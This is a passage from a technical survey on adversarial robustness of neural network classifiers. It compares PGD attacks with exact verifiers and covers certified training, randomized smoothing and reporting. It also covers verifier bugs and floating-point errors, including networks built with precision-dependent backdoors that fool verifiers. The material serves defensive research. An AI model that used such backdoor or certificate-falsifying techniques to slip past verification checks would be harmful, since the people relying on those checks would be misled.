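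The plane covers only two of the image's 784 dimensions, so the plot can't rule out a route to the adversarial example through the others. The attack was also untargeted. A run aimed at the class "two", or one that halved its step size when progress stalled, might have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues don't report trying either on this image.

### The same attack on whole test sets

Gowal and colleagues also ran the 200-step attack with ten restarts on full test sets. They gave the solver ten minutes per image, tried a linear program if the solver timed out, and counted the image as breakable if both failed. Their verified error may therefore be higher than the true error, so the shares in the last column are lower bounds.

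| Training of MNIST network | ε | Error before attack | Error under PGD | Verified error | PGD's success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% | At least 94% |
| Dual linear-programming bound | 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% | At least 92% |
| Dual linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | At least 94% |
| Interval bounds | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | At least 90% |
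| Interval bounds | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | At least 79% |
| Interval bounds | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | At least 70% |
| Interval bounds | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | At least 66% |

Tjeng and colleagues also used the dual bound for the networks they describe as trained for certification. On their two networks at ε = 0.3, PGD found adversarial examples for 66% and 79% of the images that had them, compared with at least 94% here. The comparison is rough because the networks come from separate training runs, but it suggests that a stronger attack would have succeeded on many of the images their attack missed.

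An experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion. On another MNIST network at ε = 0.4, Lee and Chandrakasan's ordinary PGD missed adversarial examples for about 2.6% of the test images. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD missed them for 9.8% at the same ε.

The results for the networks trained with interval bounds are harder to interpret. The last three rows show the same error before the attack because they describe one network, trained for ε = 0.4 and tested at three values of ε. PGD's minimum share falls from 79% to 66% as ε grows. But at ε = 0.3, the interval bound alone showed that the error was at most 8.21%, and the solver lowered this limit only to 8.05%. That leaves 193 images that PGD did not break and that have no certificate. Gowal and colleagues don't say how many of these the solver broke and how many it failed to settle, so PGD may have missed far fewer than 193.

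### Comparing distances instead of counts

An attack can also be judged by how close it comes to the smallest change that causes an error. This measure doesn't depend on ε, and it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. Marro and Lombardi know of only one earlier comparison of this kind, which Carlini, Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It tested one attack, using 90 MNIST images and a network with about 20,000 parameters.

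Marro and Lombardi compared seven attacks with exact distances on 18 small networks, in the 45,000-core-hour experiment described in the previous section. They computed the exact distances with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For attacks that need a fixed ε, such as PGD, they lowered ε until the attack failed, then used binary search to find the smallest ε at which it still succeeded. Each PGD run took up to 5,000 steps.

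The table shows how much farther away, on average, each attack's adversarial examples were than the nearest ones. The last row uses the closest example that any of the seven attacks found for each image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| FGSM (one step) | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
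| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

Together the attacks came much closer to the exact distance than any of them did alone. Even the Brendel–Bethge attack, which did very badly by itself on CIFAR-10, slightly improved the combined result there. Random noise and FGSM contributed nothing. The combined distance was within 1/255 (the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image) of the exact one in 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

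Extra computation helped less than variety. With settings that took about eight hours on one desktop computer, the combined excess was 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly better than that of the far longer runs.

Across individual networks, the combined excess ranged from 0.3% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.8% on one MNIST network. For all six architectures, it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Attacks may therefore be least accurate on adversarially trained networks, which are the ones people most want to test with them.

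### From distances to missed examples

The 4% excess and the 43% of breakable images missed differ so much partly because the 43% comes from PGD alone, in a version that may have been much weaker. The two measures can also differ for the same attack.

Suppose an attack overestimates every distance by 4.1%. At ε = 0.1, it breaks every image whose nearest adversarial example is closer than about 0.096 and misses those between 0.096 and 0.1. If the distances of the breakable images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the attack misses about 4% of these images, but it misses half of them if half of the distances lie between 0.096 and 0.1. With an overestimate of 11%, as for PGD alone on MNIST, the attack misses images with distances between about 0.090 and 0.1.

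This fits the finding that PGD's misses cluster near ε. It also means that the choice of ε matters, because training for a particular ε pushes adversarial examples outwards and may leave many of them just inside the boundary, where a small error in distance is enough for PGD to miss them.

The overestimates are regular enough to correct for. Marro and Lombardi found that a linear function of the combined attacks' distance predicts the exact distance with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. They then fitted more cautious lines, chosen so that only 1% of exact distances should fall below the prediction. On images held out from the fitting, the actual figure averaged between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests and 4.1% in the other.

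Such a prediction is a statistical estimate, not a certificate. If the cautious line predicts a distance greater than ε, the image is probably robust, but about one prediction in a hundred will be too high. Fitting the line also requires exact distances for a sample of images on the same network. The method could therefore save time on a network that a verifier can handle only slowly, but it cannot calibrate an attack on a network too large to verify.

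### The networks that have exact answers

These comparisons require the verifier to finish. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can take hundreds of seconds on a network that processes an image in a few milliseconds, even when the network was trained to be easier to verify. Faster verifiers have appeared since, but the published comparisons cover a narrow range of networks.

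Only five of the eleven cases that Tjeng and colleagues tested have an exact answer for every image. Four are small convolutional networks trained for certification. The fifth is a network with 400 hidden units, trained adversarially with a penalty on the size of its weights. For their largest network, with 107,496 units, only 0.31% of images remained undecided, but it misclassifies 73% of CIFAR-10 images before any attack.

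Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that were both reasonably accurate and possible to verify. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks still classify only 48% to 56% of images correctly.

For more capable networks, the range of possible shares can be too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and attacked them at ε = 1/255. An adversarially trained network had an error of 51.52% before the attack and 70.03% under PGD, but the only upper bound they could verify on its error under attack was the trivial 100%. PGD's success share for this network is therefore between 38% and 100%. For a network trained with interval bounds, the share is at least 70%, but that network misclassifies 84% of the images without any attack.

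It is unclear whether PGD does better or worse on networks that nobody can verify than on those that can be verified. Training for certification makes more units stable, so the network is closer to linear within the perturbation set and the gradient should be a better guide. That would make PGD look better in these comparisons than it is elsewhere. But the low shares of 57% and 66% come from networks trained this way, at large values of ε. Mądry and colleagues found tightly bunched losses with 100,000 random starts, which suggests that PGD may do well on at least some networks without certificates.

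The images are also a selected sample, because Marro and Lombardi left out every case in which the solver failed to establish the exact distance. The solver succeeded on all the images for one CIFAR-10 architecture, but for another it succeeded on only 56% after ordinary training and 59% after adversarial training. If attacks do worse on images that are hard to verify, the reported averages overstate how well the attacks perform.

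The vision transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification contest has the opposite bias. It excludes images that PGD could break, so PGD's success rate would be lower there than on an ordinary test set.

Changing the network can make an exact comparison possible. Tjeng and colleagues took the network trained with a semidefinite bound, set the smallest 80% of its hidden-layer weights and 25% of its output weights to zero, and rescaled the others. Its error before any attack barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The modified network's true error is between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the original network's true error were also no higher than 18.26%, the lower bound on PGD's success share on it would rise from 28% to 52%. However, the two networks compute different functions, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other.

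Jia and Rinard change the network more drastically by using binarized networks, whose weights and hidden values are restricted to a few whole numbers. They verify these networks with a solver for logical formulas. This was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks with the same architectures, and the verified accuracy was comparable in most cases. Binarized networks could therefore supply many more exact answers. But their units switch abruptly between values, so PGD needs a smooth substitute to obtain a useful gradient. PGD's success rate on these networks would depend on the quality of that substitute and might not carry over to networks whose gradients it can use directly.

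## What to do with inputs that neither method settles

Strong attacks fail on most test images for today's most robust large classifiers, and verifiers certify almost none of those images. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. In 2026 its leading network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The highest deterministic certified accuracy at the same ε is 41.78%, which Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) reported in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. ("Deterministic" excludes certificates that hold only with a stated probability.)

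At ε = 2/255, the best certified accuracy is 65.08%, achieved with AD-CERT, a training method that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced in June 2026. RobustBench has no ranking for 2/255, but the network that leads its 8/255 ranking should have a robust accuracy of at least 73.71% at 2/255, because the smaller ε allows fewer changes to the input. That accuracy can't exceed the network's ordinary accuracy of 93.68%.

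### Two records from two networks

The attack and certified records at 8/255 belong to different networks, so the 32-point gap between them is not the undecided share of any one network. SortNet, an unusual architecture, holds the certified record but classifies only 54.75% of unaltered images correctly, so at most 13% of the test images can be undecided for it. RobustBench gives no certified accuracy for the network with the attack record, so that network's undecided share could be as high as 73.71%.

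The table compares attacks and certificates on the same networks. The adversarially trained networks come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). De Palma ran a complete verifier on the first 500 test images for up to 600 seconds each. CROWN-IBP is an older training method that combines interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds, and its figures come from RobustBench.

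| Training | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | About 72 points |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | About 42 points |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.40 points |

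The difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is an upper limit on the share of undecided inputs, because the verifier may have found adversarial examples that the attack missed. Training for certification leaves few inputs undecided, but at a perturbation limit of 8/255 the resulting network misclassifies about half of the unaltered images.

### More solver time

On a small network, the natural first step is to run the verifier for longer, since this changes neither the network nor the question. Combining verifiers can help more. In the MNIST example from the first section, Maleki and Adibi certified more images by running a faster verifier first, and the combination took 72 minutes instead of 156. The slower verifier had often failed to converge on images that the faster one could certify. The combination still left 12% of the images undecided.

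On networks trained for certification, extra verification time soon stops helping. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. The same networks still came out best, and the total verification time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208. Extra time doesn't help much on adversarially trained networks either, but there the reason is that they have too many unstable units.

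A better search method can settle inputs that remain unsettled with extra time. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who may change up to five pixels by any amount. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a verifier has to rule out many sets at once. On small fully connected networks, their method certified 87.2% of the candidate cases in an average of 75 seconds, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier verifier. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. These results do not carry over to the l-infinity ball, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly.

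### Training a network that is easier to certify

Certified training changes the network so that the verifier's bounds become tight. The simplest version computes interval bounds on the scores and minimises the loss at the worst scores those bounds allow. Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, but training with tighter ones usually gives worse networks. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

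Interval training is too pessimistic, while adversarial training is too optimistic. For each training image,

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_interval,

where L_attack is the loss at the point PGD finds and L_worst is the true maximum over the perturbation set. Most recent methods aim between the two ends. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) L_attack + α L_interval,

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the margins in the same way before computing the loss. A third method, SABR, computes interval bounds on a small box around PGD's point instead of on the whole perturbation set.

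The mixture isn't a valid upper bound on the margin. For network C from the section on relaxations, PGD from x = 0 gives a margin of −0.5 and interval bounds give 1.9. With α = 0.1, the mixed margin is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1.9 = −0.26, which is below the true maximum of −0.1. This doesn't affect the certificates, because a sound verifier computes them from scratch after training.

Lowering α raises accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then drops sharply once the network becomes too hard to verify. In AD-CERT's tests on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, α ranged only from 0.0005 to 0.05.

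Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that has good accuracy but can be certified on almost no inputs. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT replaces the attack loss with the difference between the network's class probabilities at the point PGD finds and the teacher's probabilities at the unaltered image. The teacher's probabilities give the network a finite target, whereas the loss in ordinary adversarial training keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

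The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as "ordinary accuracy / certified accuracy". Kaulen and colleagues tuned the first four methods. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
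| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.75% / 41.78% |

Certified accuracy has improved slowly. CTBench is a library that retrained the main methods under common conditions. Its best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.41% in 2025, so AD-CERT's gain is 0.67 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because retraining with a different random seed can change the result by that much. They conclude that progress has stalled at 8/255, since well-tuned interval training does about as well as its successors.

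SortNet instead gets its certificates from its design, which guarantees that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A change of ε can therefore lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε proves robustness. At ε = 8/255 the threshold is 0.063, and one run of the network is enough to check the lead. Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 36.50% to 41.78% by adding 10 million synthetic images to the training data and keeping all other settings the same. The design does worse at 2/255, where the table's figure is for a version trained without synthetic images.

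In exchange, AD-CERT's networks are less accurate than their teachers on unaltered images, by 9 percentage points at 2/255 and 20 points at 8/255. Adversarial training had already reduced the teachers' accuracy somewhat. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar architecture and found that the RobustBench networks were 7.59 points less accurate on average.

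On easier tasks, the drop in ordinary accuracy can be small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT lost 0.58 points and certified 93.98% of the images, slightly more than the 93.83% that its teacher classified correctly under attack.

### Certifying a noise-averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a different classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the network gives this answer with probability p. Shifting the input by an l2 distance of s can lower the probability, but not below

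Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can't change while this value is above one half, so the smoothed classifier is robust within a radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. In one experiment, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* used σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. It drew 100 noisy copies to pick the likely answer, then 10,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on p with an error probability of 0.001. Suppose the classifier gives that answer for 9,000 of the 10,000 copies. The lower bound is then about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, and R is about 0.31. If the lower bound is less than one half, the classifier abstains.

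The method's great advantage is that its formula doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture. But each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 5,000 could include about five false ones. The certificates also apply only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each prediction.

Smoothing also suits l2 changes better than l-infinity changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of the l-infinity ball are √3072 × ε, or about 55ε, from its centre in l2 distance. Covering the ball requires an l2 radius of 0.43 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed 0.80, even if the model classifies every copy the same way. Reaching 1.74 would require about four trillion copies, all classified the same way. More noise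 would increase the radius but make the images harder to classify.

### Estimating how common failures are

Another option is to draw random points from the perturbation set and count the errors. If a million draws produce no errors, the rule of three from the section on restarts gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million points in the set are adversarial examples. Sampling needs no gradient and works on any network.

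The estimate is useful if the changes are random, as with sensor noise, but almost useless against an attacker. For example, if all 3,072 weights of a linear classifier have the same size w, an attacker can move the margin by 3,072wε. A change drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball of radius ε moves the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of wε√(3072/3) = 32wε, so the attacker's change is 96 standard deviations.

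If the correct class leads by ten standard deviations, a random change causes an error less than once in 10²¹ draws, but an attacker can cause an error by changing each pixel by about a tenth of the allowed amount. Similarly, random noise was by far the weakest of the attacks on networks that Marro and Lombardi compared.

### Reporting the result

A report should allow readers to reconstruct the interval that contains true robust accuracy and to judge whether more effort would narrow it. It therefore needs:

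- ordinary, attacked and certified accuracy for the same network and the same inputs, with the number of inputs;
- the share of inputs that neither the attack nor the verifier settled;
- the perturbation set, with ε on the original pixel scale;
- the attack's loss, steps, step size and restarts, and any changes made to suit the defence;
- the verifier, its time limit per input and the hardware;
- the data used to choose the training settings.

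Omitting any of these can mislead. De Palma's comparison of teachers and students gives a TinyImageNet network a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an attacked accuracy of 32.30%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy on the same images, but these figures cover different ones. The certified figure is for the first 500 test images, and the attacked figure is for the whole test set, on which similar networks have a certified accuracy of about 27.6%.

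Estimates of certified accuracy are even less reliable when the sample is very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists the certified accuracy of its teachers as approximately zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images. After ten failures, the true share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of 500 images for a similar TinyImageNet teacher. At that rate, it would certify none of ten random images about 15% of the time.

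Accuracy under attack also needs a date, because a later attack may lower it. RobustBench therefore lists the best known estimate alongside the AutoAttack result. MeanSparse, a defence that filters values inside a network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel still gives this as the highest robust accuracy. An attack adapted to the filter lowered the score to 73.10%, which puts the network behind the current leader. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

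Choosing training settings on the test set inflates certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did this to match common practice, then repeated the search with separate validation data. At 2/255, the resulting networks were strictly worse. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend reporting a range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, since a single network can make a method look better or worse than it is.

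An undecided input may still be certified at a smaller ε. The audit with canaries tested one certified network at 14 values of ε from 0 to 16/255 and recorded the largest at which each image had a certificate. This record distinguishes an image certified up to 7/255 from one with no certificate at any positive ε, although both count as uncertified at 8/255.

### Which number should guide a decision

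Some researchers rely on strong attacks adapted to each defence because the networks that verifiers can certify are much less accurate. SortNet's robust accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy of 54.75%. The leading network on RobustBench could be less robust than that only if attacks had missed adversarial examples on at least 19% of the test images, which would be a large error for a well-tested network. When RobustBench records a better attack on a network with ordinary adversarial training and no added components, the network's recorded robust accuracy usually falls by less than 0.1 points. The large drops are mostly for networks with unusual components.

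RobustBench explains that it focuses on defences tested by attack because it is unclear which approaches really improve robustness and which only defeat particular attacks. It doesn't exclude certified networks, but refers readers interested in certificates to other work.

Others accept only certificates as evidence of robustness. Altstidl and colleagues argue that a certificate protects against future attacks, whereas later attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had passed every earlier test. The small corrections on RobustBench don't refute this argument, because they reflect only the attacks tried so far. An attacker can also choose the inputs on which the network is weakest, and an average over a test set can hide that weakness.

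Whether to use attacked or certified accuracy depends on the decision. Attacked accuracy is the better guide for choosing between two large classifiers, since choosing by certified accuracy would select a network that is wrong almost half the time without any attack. But only a certificate can show that no allowed change alters an answer. If a system's safety depends on that, it has to treat an undecided input as unsafe, for example by passing it to a person.

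### Networks too large to certify

This choice rarely arises for large networks, because few useful certificates exist for them. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist certified 14.12% of the test images at ε = 1/255 and classified 28.62% correctly without an attack. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison average 73.12% accuracy without an attack and 46.69% under attack at ε = 4/255.

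Large language models are even further from useful certificates. Their inputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), so the perturbation set might contain every way of inserting 20 tokens into a request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible insertions at a single position. A verifier can enclose them in a continuous set, but it then has to propagate bounds through a network with billions of weights. Such bounds were too loose to be useful even for the much smaller Mamba text classifier from the first section.

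The property to prove is also harder to define for a language model. For a classifier, robustness means that one score stays above the others. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and whether the answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Proving that the model never begins its reply with a particular word would not rule out a harmful reply that begins differently.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size, but the Gaussian noise it usually adds can't be applied to words. A version for text needs a different random change, such as deleting words, and can certify only against the kinds of edit covered by that change. It also has to run the model many times for each answer.

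Developers therefore test language models mainly by having people or programs search for inputs that produce forbidden output. These attacks are still improving, now with help from coding agents, and for most large models the best proven lower bound on robustness is zero.

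## Checking what a certificate covers and whether it is correct

A certificate rules out every adversarial example in one perturbation set around one input of one network. It does not cover changes outside that set, and it may be false if the verifier has a bug or ignores rounding errors.

### Changes outside the certificate

A certificate doesn't extend to a larger ε. For example, Network B from the section on running PGD is robust on [−1, 1] but has an adversarial example at −1.5, where g = 0.05.

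Small movements of an object can also take an image outside the set. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn a black pixel at its edge white, a change ten times as large as an l-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 allows. A slight rotation can do the same to pixels away from the centre.

A verifier can cover changes such as camera movements or slanted digits if someone describes them as a perturbation set. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark for camera movements, MetaRoom. Its designers computed the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every image within those limits. The movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark covers slanted digits by placing a network that generates them in front of the classifier. A certificate then holds for the images this generator can produce, which may not include every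 slanted digit a camera would record.

High certified accuracy on a test set doesn't certify the network's prediction on a new image. A fast verifier can check the new image when it arrives, but if nobody knows the correct label, the certificate proves only that the network gives the same answer, possibly a wrong one, for every allowed perturbation of the image.

Preprocessing can enlarge a change before it reaches the network. Suppose a camera sharpens each photograph by replacing every pixel with five times its value minus the values of its four neighbours. Changing each original pixel by ε can change a sharpened pixel by 9ε, so a certificate for ε = 0.01 on the sharpened image covers changes of only about 0.001 to the original. Averaging neighbouring pixels never enlarges the largest change, so a certificate for ε = 0.01 on the averaged image would also cover changes of 0.01 to the original.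 Retraining the network or compressing its weights produces a different network, which needs its own certificates.

### Bugs in verifiers

Zhou and colleagues built networks in which some inputs have planted adversarial examples that strong attacks missed, so any certificate for those inputs is false. On the networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified 10 of the 20 such inputs when they split on hidden units.

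An average-pooling layer slides a window across its inputs by a fixed distance, called the stride, and outputs the mean of each window. Both verifiers computed bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the stride equals the width of the window. For example, a window of width two with a stride of one turns the values a, b and c into (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, but with a stride of two it outputs only (a + b)/2. When a layer's stride differed from its window width, the library computed bounds for a different network and gave no warning. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

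The 2023 version of Marabou certified 19 of the 20 planted inputs on vision transformers, and all ten on a network with tanh units. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the optimisation software Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. In that year's verification contest, Marabou had reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. No participant found a counterexample in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

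Passing this test is only modest evidence that a verifier is correct. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank ε and the ranges of the hidden units by a chosen fraction. On the four networks they tried, the planted examples exposed the bug only once the fraction reached 26% to 50%, so a verifier that understated every range by a fifth would have passed.

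### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 equals 1. In 64-bit arithmetic both equal 1. A network's scores therefore depend slightly on the precision and on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed at once.

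These differences matter when the maximum of g is very close to zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) created such cases by darkening images until the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues only just certified them. They used the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the correct class had almost no lead, then added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ until the real network misclassified the image. They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same networks. The attack succeeded in half of the 64 cases on the implementation with the largest rounding errors, and in 20% of the cases on the other four.

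Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, left the test images unaltered and chose ε instead. They found an adversarial example, measured its l2 distance from the original, and used a verifier to try to certify exactly that distance. For neural networks, they computed the distance in ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some of their examples may lie slightly outside the certified ball. Rounding can change the results greatly. On linear classifiers trained on MNIST, their highest success rate was 23.24% with the rounded distance but only 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the distance.

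Neither experiment shows how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an ordinary image at an ε fixed in advance. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on three networks, using a certifier that computes with exact fractions. It certifies an image only if the correct class's lead exceeds Lε, where L is a proven limit on how fast the lead can change. PGD searched for counterexamples among ordinary 8-bit images and found none.

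Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling its effect in the output layer. This barely changes the networks in real arithmetic, but the large values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images, but some of those certificates were now false.

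| Attack | Certificates tested | What the attacker chose | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | Mixed-integer, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 82 of 320 cases (26%) |
| Jin and colleagues | Mixed-integer, ordinary MNIST network | ε | 1,531 of 9,671 (16%) |
| Jin and colleagues | Mixed-integer, MNIST network with only positive hidden weights | ε | 5,108 of 8,406 (61%) |
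| Jin and colleagues | β-CROWN, network with one hidden unit | ε | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Murray | Exact fractions, three unaltered networks | Neither image nor ε | None |
| Murray | Exact fractions, altered MNIST network | Weights | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
| Murray | Exact fractions, altered CIFAR-10 network | Weights | 370 (7.9%) |

Rounding therefore seems a minor risk at the usual values of ε if the network's owner trained it normally. The risk is greater with a network from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can choose the weights.

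Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this freedom to hide backdoors. They added units that use sums like the one above to detect the precision or the order of addition, then change the network's labels depending on the result. One of their MNIST networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate on images in batches of ten but 0.11% on the same images one at a time.

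All eight verifiers in the study detected the backdoor that depended on batch size, but they all missed the one that depended on precision. They also missed a harder backdoor based on the order of addition, although none of the study's eight computing environments triggered it.

### Allowing for rounding

One remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. When Jin and colleagues applied it to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to zero. But Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals can exclude the deployed network's output if the verifier adds numbers in a different order than the network does. The verifier must therefore account for the order and precision that the deployed system will use.

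Outward rounding also widens the bounds at every step. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that rounds outward, on five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, and it certified almost nothing on four of them.

Murray's own method bounds the rounding separately. Suppose rounding can change the correct class's lead by at most δ at any input in the perturbation set. The computed lead at the original input may be too high by δ, and the lead at an altered input may come out too low by δ. A lead of more than

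Lε + 2δ

is therefore enough for a certificate. The method rejected every certificate that Murray's attacks had refuted, and takes milliseconds per image. It reduced certified accuracy noticeably only on CIFAR-10, where measurements in higher precision recovered most of the loss. It covers only fully connected networks and l2 changes, and needs networks with a small L.

A simpler remedy is to require a safety margin, for example by accepting a certificate only if the upper bound on g is below −0.001 instead of zero. This takes almost no computation and should cover ordinary rounding errors, though it also rejects some valid certificates. But no fixed margin is safe for every network. Jin and colleagues report constructing linear classifiers that have adversarial examples inside the certified radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from it.

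Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting weights and hidden values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes all the numerical error. The binarized networks from the section on measuring attacks work this way, but they need special training.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that this helps because verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct, whereas a small checker may be simple enough.

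Network C gives an example of such a proof. After the verifier splits unit 3, one branch covers the inputs from 0.9 to 1, where g(x) = 10.7 − 12x. An adversarial example there would have to satisfy

12x ≤ 10.7 and −x ≤ −0.9.

Multiplying the second inequality by 12 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The proof for this branch consists of the multipliers 1 and 12. The checker confirms that neither is negative, that x cancels and that the right-hand side is below zero. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives these as the conditions for this kind of proof, called a Farkas certificate, and requires the checker to use exact fractions.

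The other branch needs its own multipliers. In general, the full proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's splits and has a list of multipliers at the end of each branch (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). Storing the whole tree may take a lot of memory even for a small network (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear units, including ReLU. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built a checker for these proofs and proved the checker correct. Most other verifiers offer nothing similar, so users of the fastest tools usually have to trust the whole program.

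A checker catches mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but only if it has the right description of the network. If its inequalities came from code that misread the stride of a pooling layer, it could confirm a valid proof about the wrong network. Using exact fractions doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network either, as Murray's altered networks show.

### Running a second verifier

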